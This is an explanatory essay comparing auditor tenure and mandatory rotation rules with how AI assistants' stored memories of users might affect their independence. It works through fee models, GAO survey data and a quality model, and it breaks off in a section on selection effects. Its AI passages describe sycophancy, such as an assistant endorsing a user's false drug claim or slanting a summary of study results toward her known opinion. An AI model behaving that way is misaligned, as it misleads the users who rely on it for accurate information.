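# Do long relationships make auditors, advisers and AI assistants more deferential?

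## Tenure, rotation and AI memory: the basic terms

An auditor checks a company's accounts, a bank examiner checks a bank, and an adviser tells a client whether a plan is sound. People in these jobs often deal with the same party for years, and regulators have long worried that they grow more deferential as the relationship lengthens. Many regulators make auditors give up a client after a fixed term. Several AI assistants now store notes about their users and use them in later conversations, and some researchers suspect that this history also pushes an assistant towards telling users what they want to hear.

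Deference means giving a person's view or wish more weight than the evidence or the rules justify. Capture goes further, with a checker coming to serve the interests of the party it should be checking.

People disagree about how a long relationship affects a checker. Some expect familiarity to weaken independence. Others argue that good judgement requires knowledge that only comes with years of service, and that an auditor in the first year at an insurance company understands little of the business. A third group thinks the number of years matters little by itself, and that who pays the checker and who can dismiss them matter far more.

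### What auditors do, and who pays them

A company's managers write its financial statements, the published account of what the company earned, owns and owes. An external auditor is an outside accountant, usually from an accounting firm, who examines those statements and gives a formal opinion on whether they are fair. The audit team tests samples of transactions rather than rechecking every one, reads contracts, and questions managers about their estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay or how fast a factory loses value. Because these estimates are open to argument, an auditor has room to give way to managers on them.

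*The Impact of Auditor Rotation, Audit Firm Rotation and Non-Audit Services* (Velte and Loy, 2018), a review of 103 studies, describes the audit as a task that investors delegate because they lack the time and professional resources to do it themselves. However, the company being audited negotiates the fee with the auditor and pays it.

Lawmakers have given audit committees a role in choosing a company's auditor. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires a public company's audit committee, a group drawn from its board of directors, to approve the auditor's engagement in advance. In the European Union, the audit committee must normally run a selection procedure, put forward at least two candidates and justify its preference for one, according to the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site. The shareholders' meeting then makes the choice.

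*Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), a set of staff answers to common questions published by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covers clients who pay late. If a client owes old fees for a long time, and the debt becomes large relative to the fee for the current audit, the staff may question the auditor's independence, because the auditor may appear to have a direct interest in how well the client does. An auditor also fails the general test of independence if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially, whatever the auditor's actual state of mind.

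Audit firm tenure is the number of years an accounting firm has served the same client, and audit partner tenure is the number of years the individual partner in charge, a senior member of the firm, has done so. If a firm audits a manufacturer for thirty years and changes the partner in charge every five, its firm tenure reaches thirty years but no partner's tenure exceeds five. Mandatory rotation is a rule that a firm or partner must stop serving a client after a fixed number of years. A new partner from the same firm takes over its files, much of its team and its commercial interest in keeping the client. A new firm has no stake in the earlier audits, but it also lacks most of the old firm's knowledge of the client.

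Bank examiners work for a government agency. They inspect a bank's loans, controls and management, grade its condition and press it to fix any problems. The bank does not choose its examiners. Credit rating analysts work for private companies that publish ratings of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Both jobs have their own rotation rules.

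### The rotation rules now in force for auditors

The United States requires audit partners to rotate but lets a firm keep a client indefinitely. The European Union limits the tenure of both partners and firms. Its limit on firms applies to "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. In Britain, the partner in charge of auditing such an entity may serve at most five years, according to *Rotation of audit partners and staff* by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body.

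| Who must rotate | Longest service | Time away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lead partner and concurring partner | 5 years | 5 years | Code of Federal Regulations |
| Other US audit partners | 7 years | 2 years | Code of Federal Regulations |
| US audit firms | No limit | None | Velte and Loy |
| EU key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years | EUR-Lex |
| EU audit firms | 10 years, with extensions | 4 years | EUR-Lex |
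| UK partner in charge, public-interest entities | 5 years | 5 years | ICAEW |

The lead partner runs the audit, and the concurring partner reviews the work before the firm issues its opinion. If either stays past the limit, the whole firm no longer counts as independent of that client. Firms with fewer than five public-company clients and fewer than ten partners are exempt if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the national audit regulator, reviews each of the engagements concerned at least once every three years. American rules therefore already allow outside inspection to replace rotation, at least for firms with too few partners to rotate.

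EU member states may shorten or extend the ten-year limit on audit firms. They may allow up to twenty years if the company puts the audit out to public tender when the first ten run out, or up to twenty-four if it then appoints two firms that sign a joint report. Once the time is up, the firm and the other members of its network within the EU may not audit the company for four years. The firm must also rotate its senior audit staff gradually, one person at a time. In the European Commission's *Closing keynote speech* (2025), Maria Luís Albuquerque, the EU commissioner for financial services, said these reforms were meant to improve audits and restore investors' trust in financial information.

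American regulators say partner rotation is meant to provide a "fresh look" from a new checker who has no commitment to past judgements. The SEC's staff count the years accordingly. A lead partner who has served a client for three years and then takes that client to a rival firm has only two years left, because the relationship continued. Partners at a new firm that audits the current year and re-audits the previous two have used up only one year, because nobody on the team had an earlier relationship with the managers. When a private company first sells shares to the public, partners who audited all three years of accounts in its filing have two years left. A partner who leaves the audit but still advises the client on tax has not begun the required time away.

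The CEAOB, the committee of national audit regulators in the EU, counts tenure in a similar way. Under its guidelines, if a firm drops a client and returns in less than four years, its earlier years still count toward the ten-year limit.

Rotation changes who makes the judgments, but much of the file stays in place. A departing European audit firm must give its successor access to its detailed reports to the audit committee from previous years, and to what it told the authorities about the company. The SEC's staff likewise allow a rotated partner limited conversations with the audit team about past accounting and auditing issues.

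None of this looks likely to change soon. Better Regulation's *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement*, a consolidated copy of the European text, still has the ten-year limit. ECO's *Iniciativa de Bruxelas para reformar supervisão das auditoras europeias* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to reform the supervision of audit firms, but it will not publish the details before the first quarter of 2027, and the Council and Parliament must then agree. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has denied that the agency wants weaker independence standards. He wants to modernise the standards and may revisit the rules themselves, but the Center for Audit Quality's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders* gives 2027 as the earliest date for a proposal.

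### How a language model "remembers" a user

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training sets the model's weights, the many numbers that determine those predictions. Conversations with users do not change them. After a year of daily questions from one person, the model has the same weights it had on the first day, and it uses those same weights to answer a stranger. Companies sometimes train a later version on users' conversations, but the result is one new model for everybody.

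All the information an assistant has about a particular user reaches it as text. The context is all the text a model receives when it answers. When a user types the third message in a chat, the software sends the model the developer's standing instructions, the first two messages and their answers, and the new message. The model retains nothing after it replies, so for the fourth message the software sends everything again, along with the third answer and the new message. The context has a size limit, and when a chat exceeds it, the software drops or condenses the oldest parts.

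Text about the user gets into the context in different ways. The simplest is that the context contains the earlier turns of the same conversation word for word, including everything the assistant has said. A new chat does not contain these turns unless other software carries them over.

A user profile is a short stored description of the user, such as "Teacher, lives in Leeds, prefers short answers", that the software places in the model's context. The user may write it, or software may compile it from past chats. The software usually includes the same profile whatever the question is, so the model may receive a person's occupation and politics along with a request to convert ounces to grams.

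A memory system is software that extracts notes from past conversations, stores them and adds them to later ones. Suppose the teacher mentions in March that penicillin once gave her a serious allergic reaction. After the chat, a model picks out what seems worth keeping, and the software saves a line such as "allergic to penicillin". In June she asks about a prescription from her dentist. The software searches the store for notes close in meaning to her question, finds the line and adds it to the context. Extraction can introduce errors, for instance by storing a user's guess as a fact.

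The text from these routes grows at different speeds, so "a long relationship with an assistant" is ambiguous. Earlier turns can reach the length of a book in one afternoon. A profile may stay at five lines for years. A memory store grows month by month, but the assistant may use only a handful of its notes in any one answer. The results of an experiment on hundred-turn chats may therefore have little bearing on someone who has asked one question a week since last year.

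Deleting text is also much easier than making a person forget. A memory reset removes the past conversation, the stored notes or both before the model answers. In a fresh-session review, a model checks the finished work without seeing the conversation that produced it. People compare both with the fresh look a new auditor brings. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but a new auditor inherits the previous auditor's file, whereas a reset removes some or all of the earlier record and keeps the same model weights.

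### When agreement is deference

Deference in a language model is called sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not. Agreement alone is not sycophancy, because the user is often right.

The teacher from the earlier example writes that she does not think she should take the amoxicillin her dentist prescribed. An assistant with no notes about her has good reason to push back, or at least to ask why. An assistant whose context includes the line about penicillin should agree and tell her to call the dentist, because amoxicillin is a penicillin. Here memory makes the assistant more agreeable and its answer better. If she then adds that her allergy must rule out ibuprofen too, she is wrong, because ibuprofen is an unrelated drug. Going along with her would be inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing, or failing to challenge, a user's claim that calls for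 correction or qualification.

An auditor who accepts more of a client's estimates in the ninth year than in the first may have become more deferential, or may have seen eight years of the client's estimates prove accurate. The rate of agreement alone can't show which explanation is right. Researchers who study language models can avoid this problem by asking questions with known answers and counting only the times the model agrees with a false claim. For example, if a model endorses false claims 10% of the time without a user profile and 17% of the time with one, its inappropriate agreement has risen by 7 percentage points. Audit researchers seldom know the correct answers, so they rely on indirect signs of a bad audit, such as a company later having to correct its accounts.

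Comparisons of long and short relationships can also be distorted by a selection effect, a pattern that arises because clients with long relationships differed from the others at the start. If well-run companies keep their auditors and troubled ones change them often, long tenure will be associated with clean accounts even if it has no effect on them. A researcher can avoid this problem with a language model by asking it the same question with and without the history, but nobody randomly assigns companies to auditors.

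## The view that long relationships breed capture

People who hold this view think that an auditor who expects to keep a client indefinitely will come to serve the client's managers at investors' expense. They want to limit how long one audit firm may stay. Italy adopted a nine-year limit in 1975, and Americans have debated the idea since the 1970s. It gained new political support after the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and after the financial crisis of 2008.

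### The political case for rotation

John Biggs made the argument to the US Senate's banking committee in February 2002, a few months after Enron failed. He ran TIAA-CREF, a pension fund for teachers and researchers that managed about $275 billion. As Hamilton (2012) recounts, Biggs described a lasting audit relationship as "a kind of virtual perpetuity" of fees, so valuable that the firm has every reason to placate managers. A fixed term would cut that value by two-thirds or more. He also thought Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, would have behaved differently if it had known in 1996 that a new firm would review its working papers in 1997.

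Biggs's own company, TIAA-CREF, changed audit firms twice in his decade in charge. He said the changes strengthened the audit and did not raise fees. However, the company also barred its auditor from selling it consulting or tax advice, and that rule may partly explain the good result.

The U.S. Senate committee accepted only part of Biggs's argument. In *Senate Report 107-205*, it wrote that there is "arguably an inherent conflict" when a company pays its own auditor, but it considered consulting a more substantial conflict. By then, audit firms collected an average of $2.69 in other fees for every dollar of audit fees. Congress restricted the consulting work and required audit partners to rotate, but to Biggs's regret it did not require companies to change audit firms.

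The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the same law, reopened the question in August 2011 with a concept release, a paper that invites public comment before a regulator drafts any rule. The board's chairman, James Doty, traced the problem to the "fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor" in *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation* (2011). He asked whether term limits would reduce the pressure on auditors to protect long client relationships at investors' expense. *Accounting's Big Lie*, from the watchdog group POGO, argues more bluntly that the audit firm describes itself as independent but "is dependent" because the company that hires it can also fire it.

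Doty drew on more than eight years of inspections, in which the board's staff had identified hundreds of audit failures. He had also seen firms advertise themselves to potential clients as "a partner in supporting and helping" them, and he wondered whether that attitude had contributed to the failures. He admitted that inspectors usually see only the working papers and cannot know what an auditor was thinking. But he argued that the pressures are "powerful and pervasive" whether or not anyone can tie them to a particular failure.

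This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Hitchcock (2011), in *PCAOB Issues Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*, noted that the board itself allowed for other explanations for the failures, such as inexperienced staff, and that inspectors pick the audits most likely to contain errors. The board's research into whether a lack of scepticism had caused the failures was incomplete and so far inconclusive. Hitchcock worked for Deloitte, a large audit firm that opposed rotation, but these caveats came from the regulator. Doty also did not compare failure rates between long and short engagements, which is the evidence a case for term limits most needs.

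Doty responded to the objection that a new auditor has much to learn by arguing that companies and auditors already knew how to manage a change. Nearly 52% of American public companies, he said, had changed auditors voluntarily between 2003 and 2006.

The European Commission went further. In October 2010 it raised the issue in a consultation paper, *Audit Policy: Lessons from the Crisis*. In November 2011 it proposed a limit of six years, or nine for companies that chose joint audits by two firms, according to Tysiac, an editor at the *Journal of Accountancy*. Member states and the European Parliament settled on the present limit of ten years, with extensions. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020) call this a "watered-down version" of the proposal in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*. The PCAOB dropped firm rotation in early 2014 under political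 pressure.

### What a client is worth to its auditor

The best-known form of the fee argument comes from the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo (1981). *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out her reasoning. An auditor's first year with a client costs more than later years because the team has to learn the business. Firms bid below that first-year cost to win the client, then recover the loss by charging more than their costs in later years. A firm that loses the client early never recovers the loss, so the client's ability to leave puts pressure on the auditor.

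Suppose an audit firm earns a profit of 100 a year from a client, paid at the end of each year, and discounts future profits at 10% a year. The first year's profit is worth 100 ÷ 1.1, or about 91, today, and the second year's is worth about 83. If the engagement never ends, the profits are worth a total of 100 ÷ 0.10 = 1,000 today. A term limit removes the later years from that total.

| Years of service remaining | Value today | Reduction from the open-ended value |
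|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | none |
| 20 | 851 | 15% |
| 10 | 614 | 39% |
| 5 | 379 | 62% |
| 1 | 91 | 91% |

A five-year term reduces the stake by 62% at a discount rate of 10% and by 68% at 8%, so Biggs's "two-thirds or more" is about right. The ten-year limit he recommended to the PCAOB a decade later removes much less, and the twenty years that EU states may allow remove hardly any of the stake at the start of the engagement.

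The pressure on an auditor in a dispute depends on the stake and on how likely the client is to leave over it. If refusing to accept a doubtful estimate raises the chance of immediate dismissal by 20 percentage points, the refusal costs the auditor an expected 200 when the engagement is open-ended, 76 when it has five years left and 18 when it has one.

These numbers do not predict that deference grows with time. An open-ended engagement is worth 1,000 on the first day and still 1,000 after twenty years, because the stream of future fees never gets shorter. If deference depended only on fees, an auditor without a term limit would be as deferential in year two as in year twenty, and an auditor with a five-year limit would be most deferential at the start and least at the end. The stake could still grow with tenure if the client grew or bought more services, but then the larger fees would be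 causing the deference, and a new auditor on the same fees would feel the same pressure.

The figure of 1,000 is also too high for most real clients, since companies change auditors for many reasons. If there is a 10% chance each year that the client will leave anyway, the open-ended engagement is worth only 500, and a five-year limit reduces that to about 317, a cut of 37%. Doty's figure on voluntary changes weakens his argument on this point, because the more often companies switch by choice, the less a term limit changes what an auditor has to lose.

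DeAngelo herself thought the firm's other clients gave it a reason not to give way, since they may leave if they learn that it approved bad accounts. If exposure drove away a tenth of its other clients, a firm with fifty clients worth 1,000 each would lose 4,900. It would therefore gain by giving way to keep one client only if the chance of exposure were below about 20%. A firm with five such clients would lose only 400, so it would gain by giving way even if exposure were certain. She concluded that larger firms should be more independent.

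Andersen's collapse is hard to reconcile with this argument. It was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had a great deal to lose, yet it did not survive the Enron scandal. One possible reason is that having other clients protects a firm's judgement more than an individual partner's. Biggs pointed out that auditors' own pay may depend on what their firm sells to the client. Simunic and Stein raised a more basic objection to DeAngelo's theory, that nobody had yet shown that auditors' costs fall much as they learn a client's business.

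### A successor who will read the file

Biggs's point about Andersen's working papers doesn't depend on fees. He called rotation a kind of real-time peer review. The outgoing firm wants to hand over complete papers with every problem resolved, because the incoming firm may challenge its results. ICI, the trade association for American investment funds, opposed the PCAOB's plan but reported the same argument, that auditors will be more rigorous if they know a successor will scrutinise their work.

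Researchers call this the embarrassment effect. It predicts better work in the years just before a known handover, and the most careful work in the last. An auditor with no end date never has this reason to take extra care, so the effect, like the fee mechanism, doesn't predict that audit quality will decline steadily as tenure lengthens.

Partner rotation should give auditors a weaker incentive to correct poor work than firm rotation does. A new partner who finds an old mistake has to decide whether to expose a colleague and damage their own firm's reputation. Horton and her co-authors suggest that poor work may persist for this reason as long as the firm does not expect to lose the client. A partner who knows that a rival firm will take over the audit in three years has more reason to correct it.

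### What could make deference grow

If auditors become more deferential over the years, the cause must be something that builds up, and the best-known candidate is personal familiarity. A partner who has worked with the same finance director for six years may like her, trust her and find it unpleasant to accuse her of exaggerating. Horton and colleagues also list "professional routine" among the concerns of those who favour rotation. A team that has found nothing wrong with a warehouse for five years may look less carefully in the sixth.

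Familiarity should grow the longer an audit partner serves a client and fall sharply when a new partner takes over, even if the client keeps the same firm. It should also fall if the client's finance director leaves and the partner remains. Because familiarity doesn't depend on fees, it could also affect bank examiners, who are not hired by the banks they examine. It is one possible explanation for evidence that credit ratings become more lenient the longer an analyst follows a borrower.

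An auditor's commitment to past judgements should also increase with time. Suppose a factory loses 10 in value each year, but its managers record a loss of only 6 and the auditor accepts it. After one year the accounts overstate the factory's value by 4, which the auditor could correct easily. After ten years the overstatement is 40. An auditor who objects then must explain nine earlier approvals, and investors may ask whether the old accounts need correcting.

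Replacing the partner removes only part of this commitment, because the earlier opinions carry the firm's name, while replacing the firm removes nearly all of it. If this mechanism matters, corrections of old errors should be unusually common soon after a company changes audit firms. That pattern would be strong evidence for the capture view, unless the new firms were exaggerating old problems to make their own first years look better.

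The client may also learn how to argue with its auditor. Managers learn something from each audit about which records the team samples, how large an error it will let pass and which explanations satisfy it. After eight years, they may know that the team always asks for an outside valuation of property but accepts their own forecasts of bad debts. They can then make those forecasts too optimistic. The auditor may accept more than the evidence justifies, even if it is as sceptical as ever.

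Here it is the client's managers who know how the auditor works, so the predictions differ. Changing the partner should help only a little, because the firm's methods and most of the team usually stay the same. Switching to a firm with different methods would make much of what the managers know useless. Having the existing auditor change its tests without warning would also do this, and it costs far less. If the managers leave, they take some of the knowledge with them, so the auditor's position should improve even without rotation.

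### The same view applied to AI assistants

Some researchers who study sycophancy suspect that the more an AI assistant knows about a user, the better it can predict what will please them. Experiments that add a user profile to the assistant's context test this directly.

The argument starts with training. Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to produce agreeable text. Information about a user lets the model tailor its answers to what that person would like, rather than to what most people would like.

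Suppose the assistant's notes on the teacher with the penicillin allergy also include her view that schools test children too much. She asks what a new study found about exams and pupils' anxiety, and the results are mixed. The note makes it easy to predict which results she would prefer to hear, when a model would otherwise have little basis for doing so. The model may then lead with the harmful effects and leave the rest to a final sentence.

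On this account, inappropriate agreement should increase with the amount of relevant information in the context, and the length of the relationship should matter only if it adds such information. A profile that the teacher writes on her first day could have as much effect as a year of conversations. A note that she lives in Leeds should have almost no effect, because where she lives is weak evidence of her opinion of exams. Researchers can test this by giving a model relevant and irrelevant notes of the same length and comparing its answers.

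The fee argument has a rough parallel in AI assistants. The company that runs the assistant wants to keep its subscribers, so it may train the model to be pleasant. But every user gets the same weights, so this pressure affects new users as much as long-standing subscribers. In this respect it resembles the auditor's open-ended stake of 1,000.

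## The view that long relationships build expertise

The PCAOB received more than 670 letters about its 2011 paper on firm rotation, according to its *Statement on Public Meeting On Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, described the letters as "overwhelmingly opposed" (CAQ 2012). Opponents argued that auditors get better by staying with a client, so a fixed term would remove them after they had learned how the client works.

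The number of letters is weak evidence, because many of the writers had the same interests and made the same points. *Audit Firm Perspective on Audit Firm Rotation and Enhancing Independence*, a study of letters from 15 American audit firms, found that the firms gave largely uniform reasons. But the argument is serious regardless of who makes it.

### What a new auditor has to learn

Suppose a firm audits a supermarket chain. Suppliers pay the chain rebates, and each December its managers estimate how much of that money the chain has already earned. An auditor in its eighth year with the chain knows how the contracts work and which suppliers pay late. If the estimate rises by half, that auditor can judge whether the managers' explanation makes sense. A new auditor can also see the increase, but depends much more on the managers to explain it.

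Hamilton (2012) summarised the large firms' letters on his law blog. PwC wrote that in an auditor's first years, everyone involved in a company's accounts works hard to help the audit team understand the business. The team therefore learns the business partly from the managers whose figures it must check. BDO added that the learning curve is much steeper when a company replaces its whole audit firm than when only the lead and reviewing partners change. KPMG cited some evidence that fraudulent reporting is more likely in the early years of an audit relationship.

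Managers may find a new auditor easier to mislead than a long-serving one, even if they have learned ways to get round the latter. An interviewee in Computerwoche's *Will Mandatory Auditor Rotation Help?* argues that experienced auditors are harder to persuade that an odd-looking entry is normal.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's national body, wrote that firms also build up knowledge of a client's industry over a long relationship, and that mandatory firm rotation may limit this, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA Letter to PCAOB Raises Concerns About Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* (2011). It thought changing the audit partners already gave investors the fresh look they needed.

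Many clients agreed. The Clearing House's *TCH Reiterates Opposition to Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* (2012) describes a joint letter from several trade associations, which warned that rotation would lower audit quality and leave more fraud undetected. Hamilton's *Audit Committee Chairs of Global Companies Inform PCAOB that Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2012) reports a point made by Peter Ueberroth, who chaired Coca-Cola's audit committee, that independent audit committees have had the main responsibility for hiring, overseeing and dismissing auditors since 2002. A fixed term would take some of those decisions away from them. KPMG's letter gave examples of when this could hurt, such as when a company reaches its limit during a merger or while replacing its accounting software.

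In its 2011 letter *PCAOB concept release on auditor independence and audit firm rotation*, the international accountancy body ACCA wrote that rotation may force a company to replace the best auditor with a worse one, and that the new auditor must build up knowledge of the client. ACCA saw no way for a regulator to prevent the loss of the best auditor, but thought that close cooperation between the outgoing and incoming firms could reduce the loss of knowledge. It accepted that rotation makes auditors look more independent, but warned that investors might then assume they really were.

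### The 2003 study

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not require companies to change audit firms periodically, but it ordered the General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, to study the idea. For *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), GAO surveyed the 97 audit firms with at least ten public-company clients and 330 companies chosen at random from the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies. It received answers from 74 firms, 201 chief financial officers and 191 audit committee chairs.

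The questionnaire in GAO's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Study* (2004) defined an audit failure as a case where published accounts contain a material misstatement and the auditor broke auditing standards by failing to detect it or deal with it properly. A material misstatement is an error or fraud large enough to matter to investors.

| Opinion in the GAO survey | Large audit firms | Fortune 1000 companies |
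|---|---|---|
| Changing firms raises the risk of audit failure in the early years | 79% | 79% |
| A long relationship does not raise that risk | 69% | 73% |
| Pressure to keep the client is now a moderate or stronger factor | 28% | 33% |
| It would still be one under mandatory rotation | 18% | 18% |
| Lawsuits or regulators put moderate or stronger pressure on auditors to act properly | 62% | 63% |
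| The costs of rotation would probably exceed the benefits | 85% | 92% |

More than 83% of respondents with a view said a new auditor needs at least two or three years to become familiar enough with a company. About 95% of the audit firms thought knowing the particular client was of great or very great importance in spotting misstatements.

The survey measured the opinions of people with a stake in the result. Audit firms lose clients under rotation, and chief financial officers are responsible for the accounts that auditors check. GAO also interviewed investors, regulators and consumer advocates, most of whom opposed a rotation rule at that time. However, the share of survey respondents who called the pressure to keep a client at least moderate fell from about 30% to 18% when they imagined a fixed term, so some did expect rotation to help.

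The answers about the end of the term were more damaging to the case for rotation. About 59% of the audit firms said they would probably move their most knowledgeable staff to other clients as the term ended, and most of these firms thought this would make an audit failure more likely. They expected to put their best people where they could still win business, whereas Biggs had expected an outgoing firm to take extra care because a rival would read its files.

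The firms also expected the first year to cost over 20% more than later ones. GAO added the costs of marketing, choosing a new firm and helping it settle in, and estimated that audit-related costs in the year after a change could be 43% to 128% above normal. But audit fees at the large companies GAO checked averaged only 0.04% of operating costs. A company with operating costs of $10 billion would pay about $4 million for a normal audit and perhaps $1.7 million to $5.1 million extra in the year it changed firms. Quality is therefore a better reason than cost for a large company to oppose rotation.

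GAO also examined what happened when companies changed auditors. Arthur Andersen's collapse forced many of its clients to find new firms in 2002, which was close to a natural experiment in rotation. Staff counted the companies that restated their accounts (published corrected figures) because of errors or fraud.

| Year | Restated, among companies that changed auditor | Restated, among companies that did not |
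|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| 2002 | 3.9% | 1.2% |

These figures are what one would expect if new auditors find what old ones missed or accepted. But the 2001 rate for companies that changed auditor comes from only three restatements among 28 companies, and the 2002 rate from about eight among 204. For most restatements, the public filings did not show who had found the problem, or whether it came to light before or after the change. Andersen's former clients may also have had worse accounts than other companies from the start. A separate 2003 study of 562 restating companies, described in Computerwoche, found no evidence that a change of auditor beforehand made the auditor more likely to be the one who spotted the need for a correction.

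GAO concluded that mandatory rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to strengthen independence and audit quality. It was fairly certain that rotation would add costs but found the benefits harder to predict. It left the idea open, advising the SEC and the PCAOB to watch how the new law worked for several years first. It also suggested that audit committees consider voluntarily changing firms when an auditor had stayed more than about ten years.

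### Why long service might not weaken an auditor

Opponents of rotation also have to explain why an auditor who knows a client well would use that knowledge against the client's managers. They mostly cite outside pressure on the auditor. Bloomberg News' *Audit Firms Oppose Rotation* (2012) reported that Robert Moritz, the chairman of PwC, said there was "no evidence" that poor auditing had been among the root causes of the financial crisis.

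An audit firm that approves false accounts may lose other clients, as DeAngelo argued, and investors may sue it. Lawsuits should worry a firm in its twentieth year with a client as much as one in its first, and perhaps more, since investors can point to more years of bad accounts. GAO thought the PCAOB's inspectors could also provide a fresh look, for example by paying special attention to audits where the firm had served the client for a long time or its former partners now worked for the client.

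According to Hamilton, Deloitte would have gone a little further. It accepted what it called remedial rotation, in which the PCAOB could recommend a new auditor to a company's audit committee after serious inspection findings that nothing else would resolve. Rotation would then depend on the quality of a firm's work, not the length of its tenure.

Apart from the PCAOB's inspections, all these pressures existed in some form before Enron collapsed, and they did not stop Andersen. Inspections add pressure, but the hundreds of failures that Doty reported show only that inspectors can find bad audits afterwards, not how many bad audits the threat of inspection prevents. Still, the expertise argument only requires outside pressure to keep auditors from becoming much more deferential over time.

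### Finding a misstatement and reporting it

DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that the auditor will "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, call this one of the two most cited definitions, and both sides can use it to state their claims in the same terms. The joint probability is the chance that the auditor finds a misstatement multiplied by the chance that it reports one it has found. If an auditor finds 80% of misstatements and reports 90% of those, its audits reveal 72% of all misstatements.

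People who worry about capture expect the chance of reporting a problem to fall with tenure, while defenders of long service expect the chance of finding one to rise. Both can be right, in which case the overall effect of tenure depends on which change is larger.

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. An auditor's chance of finding a misstatement is 0.60 in the first year, 0.75 in the second, 0.85 in the third and 0.90 from the fourth year on, which roughly fits the two or three years of learning in the GAO survey. The chance that the auditor reports a misstatement it has found starts at 0.95 and falls by a fixed amount each year. The table gives average audit quality over a term.

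| Yearly fall in the chance of reporting | Five-year term | Ten-year term | Better term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.81 | Ten years |
| 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 | Ten years |
| 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.73 | Almost equal |
| 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.69 | Five years |

At 0.03 a year, quality is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 in the first year, peaks at 0.77 in the fourth and falls to 0.61 in the tenth. Even in the tenth year, the auditor does better than a new one would in its first, but five-year terms still produce better audits overall because the second to fifth years are much better than the last few. At 0.01 a year, quality is still 0.77 in the tenth year, so replacing the auditor after five years would swap good audits for a poor first-year one.

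The two terms are equally good when the chance of reporting falls by about 0.021 a year. If both sides accept the learning curve, they disagree only about how fast that chance falls. An auditor that reports 95% of what it finds in the first year and 86% in the tenth should stay for ten years. If it reports only 68% in the tenth year, the company should have replaced it sooner.

This isn't enough to justify unlimited tenure. GAO found that Fortune 1000 companies had kept their auditors for 22 years on average. Even at the slower rate of decline, average quality over 22 years is about 0.74, no better than with five-year terms and worse than with ten. The case for having no limit requires an even slower decline, or one that levels off at some point.

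The result is also sensitive to the first year. If a thorough handover saves the new auditor a year of learning, its chance of finding a misstatement starts at 0.75 and reaches 0.90 in the third year. The break-even rate then drops to about 0.008, and five-year terms come out slightly better even when the chance of reporting falls by 0.01 a year. ACCA's suggestion about cooperation between firms could therefore matter as much as term length. The audit firms in the GAO survey also saw more value in access to the previous team and its papers than in extra checks of their own.

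The model ignores the cost of changing firms and the possibility that outgoing firms withdraw their best staff. It also ignores other effects of a long relationship. Routine could make an auditor worse at finding errors, and knowing the business could make it bolder about reporting them, because it would find it easier to contradict a finance director. Researchers can't directly measure the probability that an auditor finds an error or the probability that it reports one, because they seldom know what an auditor missed or kept quiet about.

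### Assistants that know their users

Developers of AI assistants make a similar case for memory. When OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024, it said that remembering earlier conversations would save users from repeating themselves and make later ones more helpful. OpenAI, like the audit firms, has a commercial interest in long relationships, but the claim is plausible.

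Suppose the teacher from the earlier examples asks whether she should leave her school and work as a private tutor. An assistant with no notes can offer only general cautions, such as that a tutor's income varies. An assistant with a note that she is applying for a mortgage can warn her that lenders often want to see a couple of years of self-employed income, so resigning now could get her application rejected. If it also knows that she has taught for years, it can skip advice on lesson planning and focus on tax and contracts. Memory lets the assistant disagree with her more precisely. In at least one experiment, personal details made a model's advice more independent.

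DeAngelo's two factors also apply to an AI assistant, which has to notice a problem with the user's plan and then tell her about it. Notes about her mortgage make the assistant more likely to notice a problem, and they help immediately, since a model doesn't need three years to learn about a client. Notes about how much she hates her job might make it less likely to tell her.

Researchers can separate the effects of expertise and deference by planting a flaw in the user's plan. If only someone who knows the user's history could see the flaw, a model with notes on that history should point it out more often than a model without them. If anyone could see the flaw, the notes should make no difference, and a model that points it out less often with notes than without them is probably being deferential.

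## The view that length itself is not the cause

According to the two views described so far, time changes the auditor by adding familiarity or knowledge. People who hold a third view think time itself has little effect. They say long relationships differ from short ones because of other factors that accompany length, such as which companies keep their auditors. They add that some causes of deference, such as who pays the auditor, are present from the first day. The equivalent claim about AI assistants is that how readily a model agrees with people depends much more on its training than on a user's history with it.

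### Which clients keep their auditors

Suppose a researcher follows 200 companies from the year each one hires a new audit firm. Half are careful companies that each have a 2% chance of publishing a misstatement in their accounts in any year, and they keep the audit firm for 15 years. The other half are troubled companies that each have a 10% chance, and they leave the audit firm after three years. No company's chance of a misstatement changes over time.

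| Years with the audit firm | Careful companies | Troubled companies | Misstatements per year | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 6% |
| 4 to 15 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 2% |

The pooled rate falls from 6% to 2% after the third year because the troubled companies have left the group. The researcher may wrongly conclude that auditors get better with experience.

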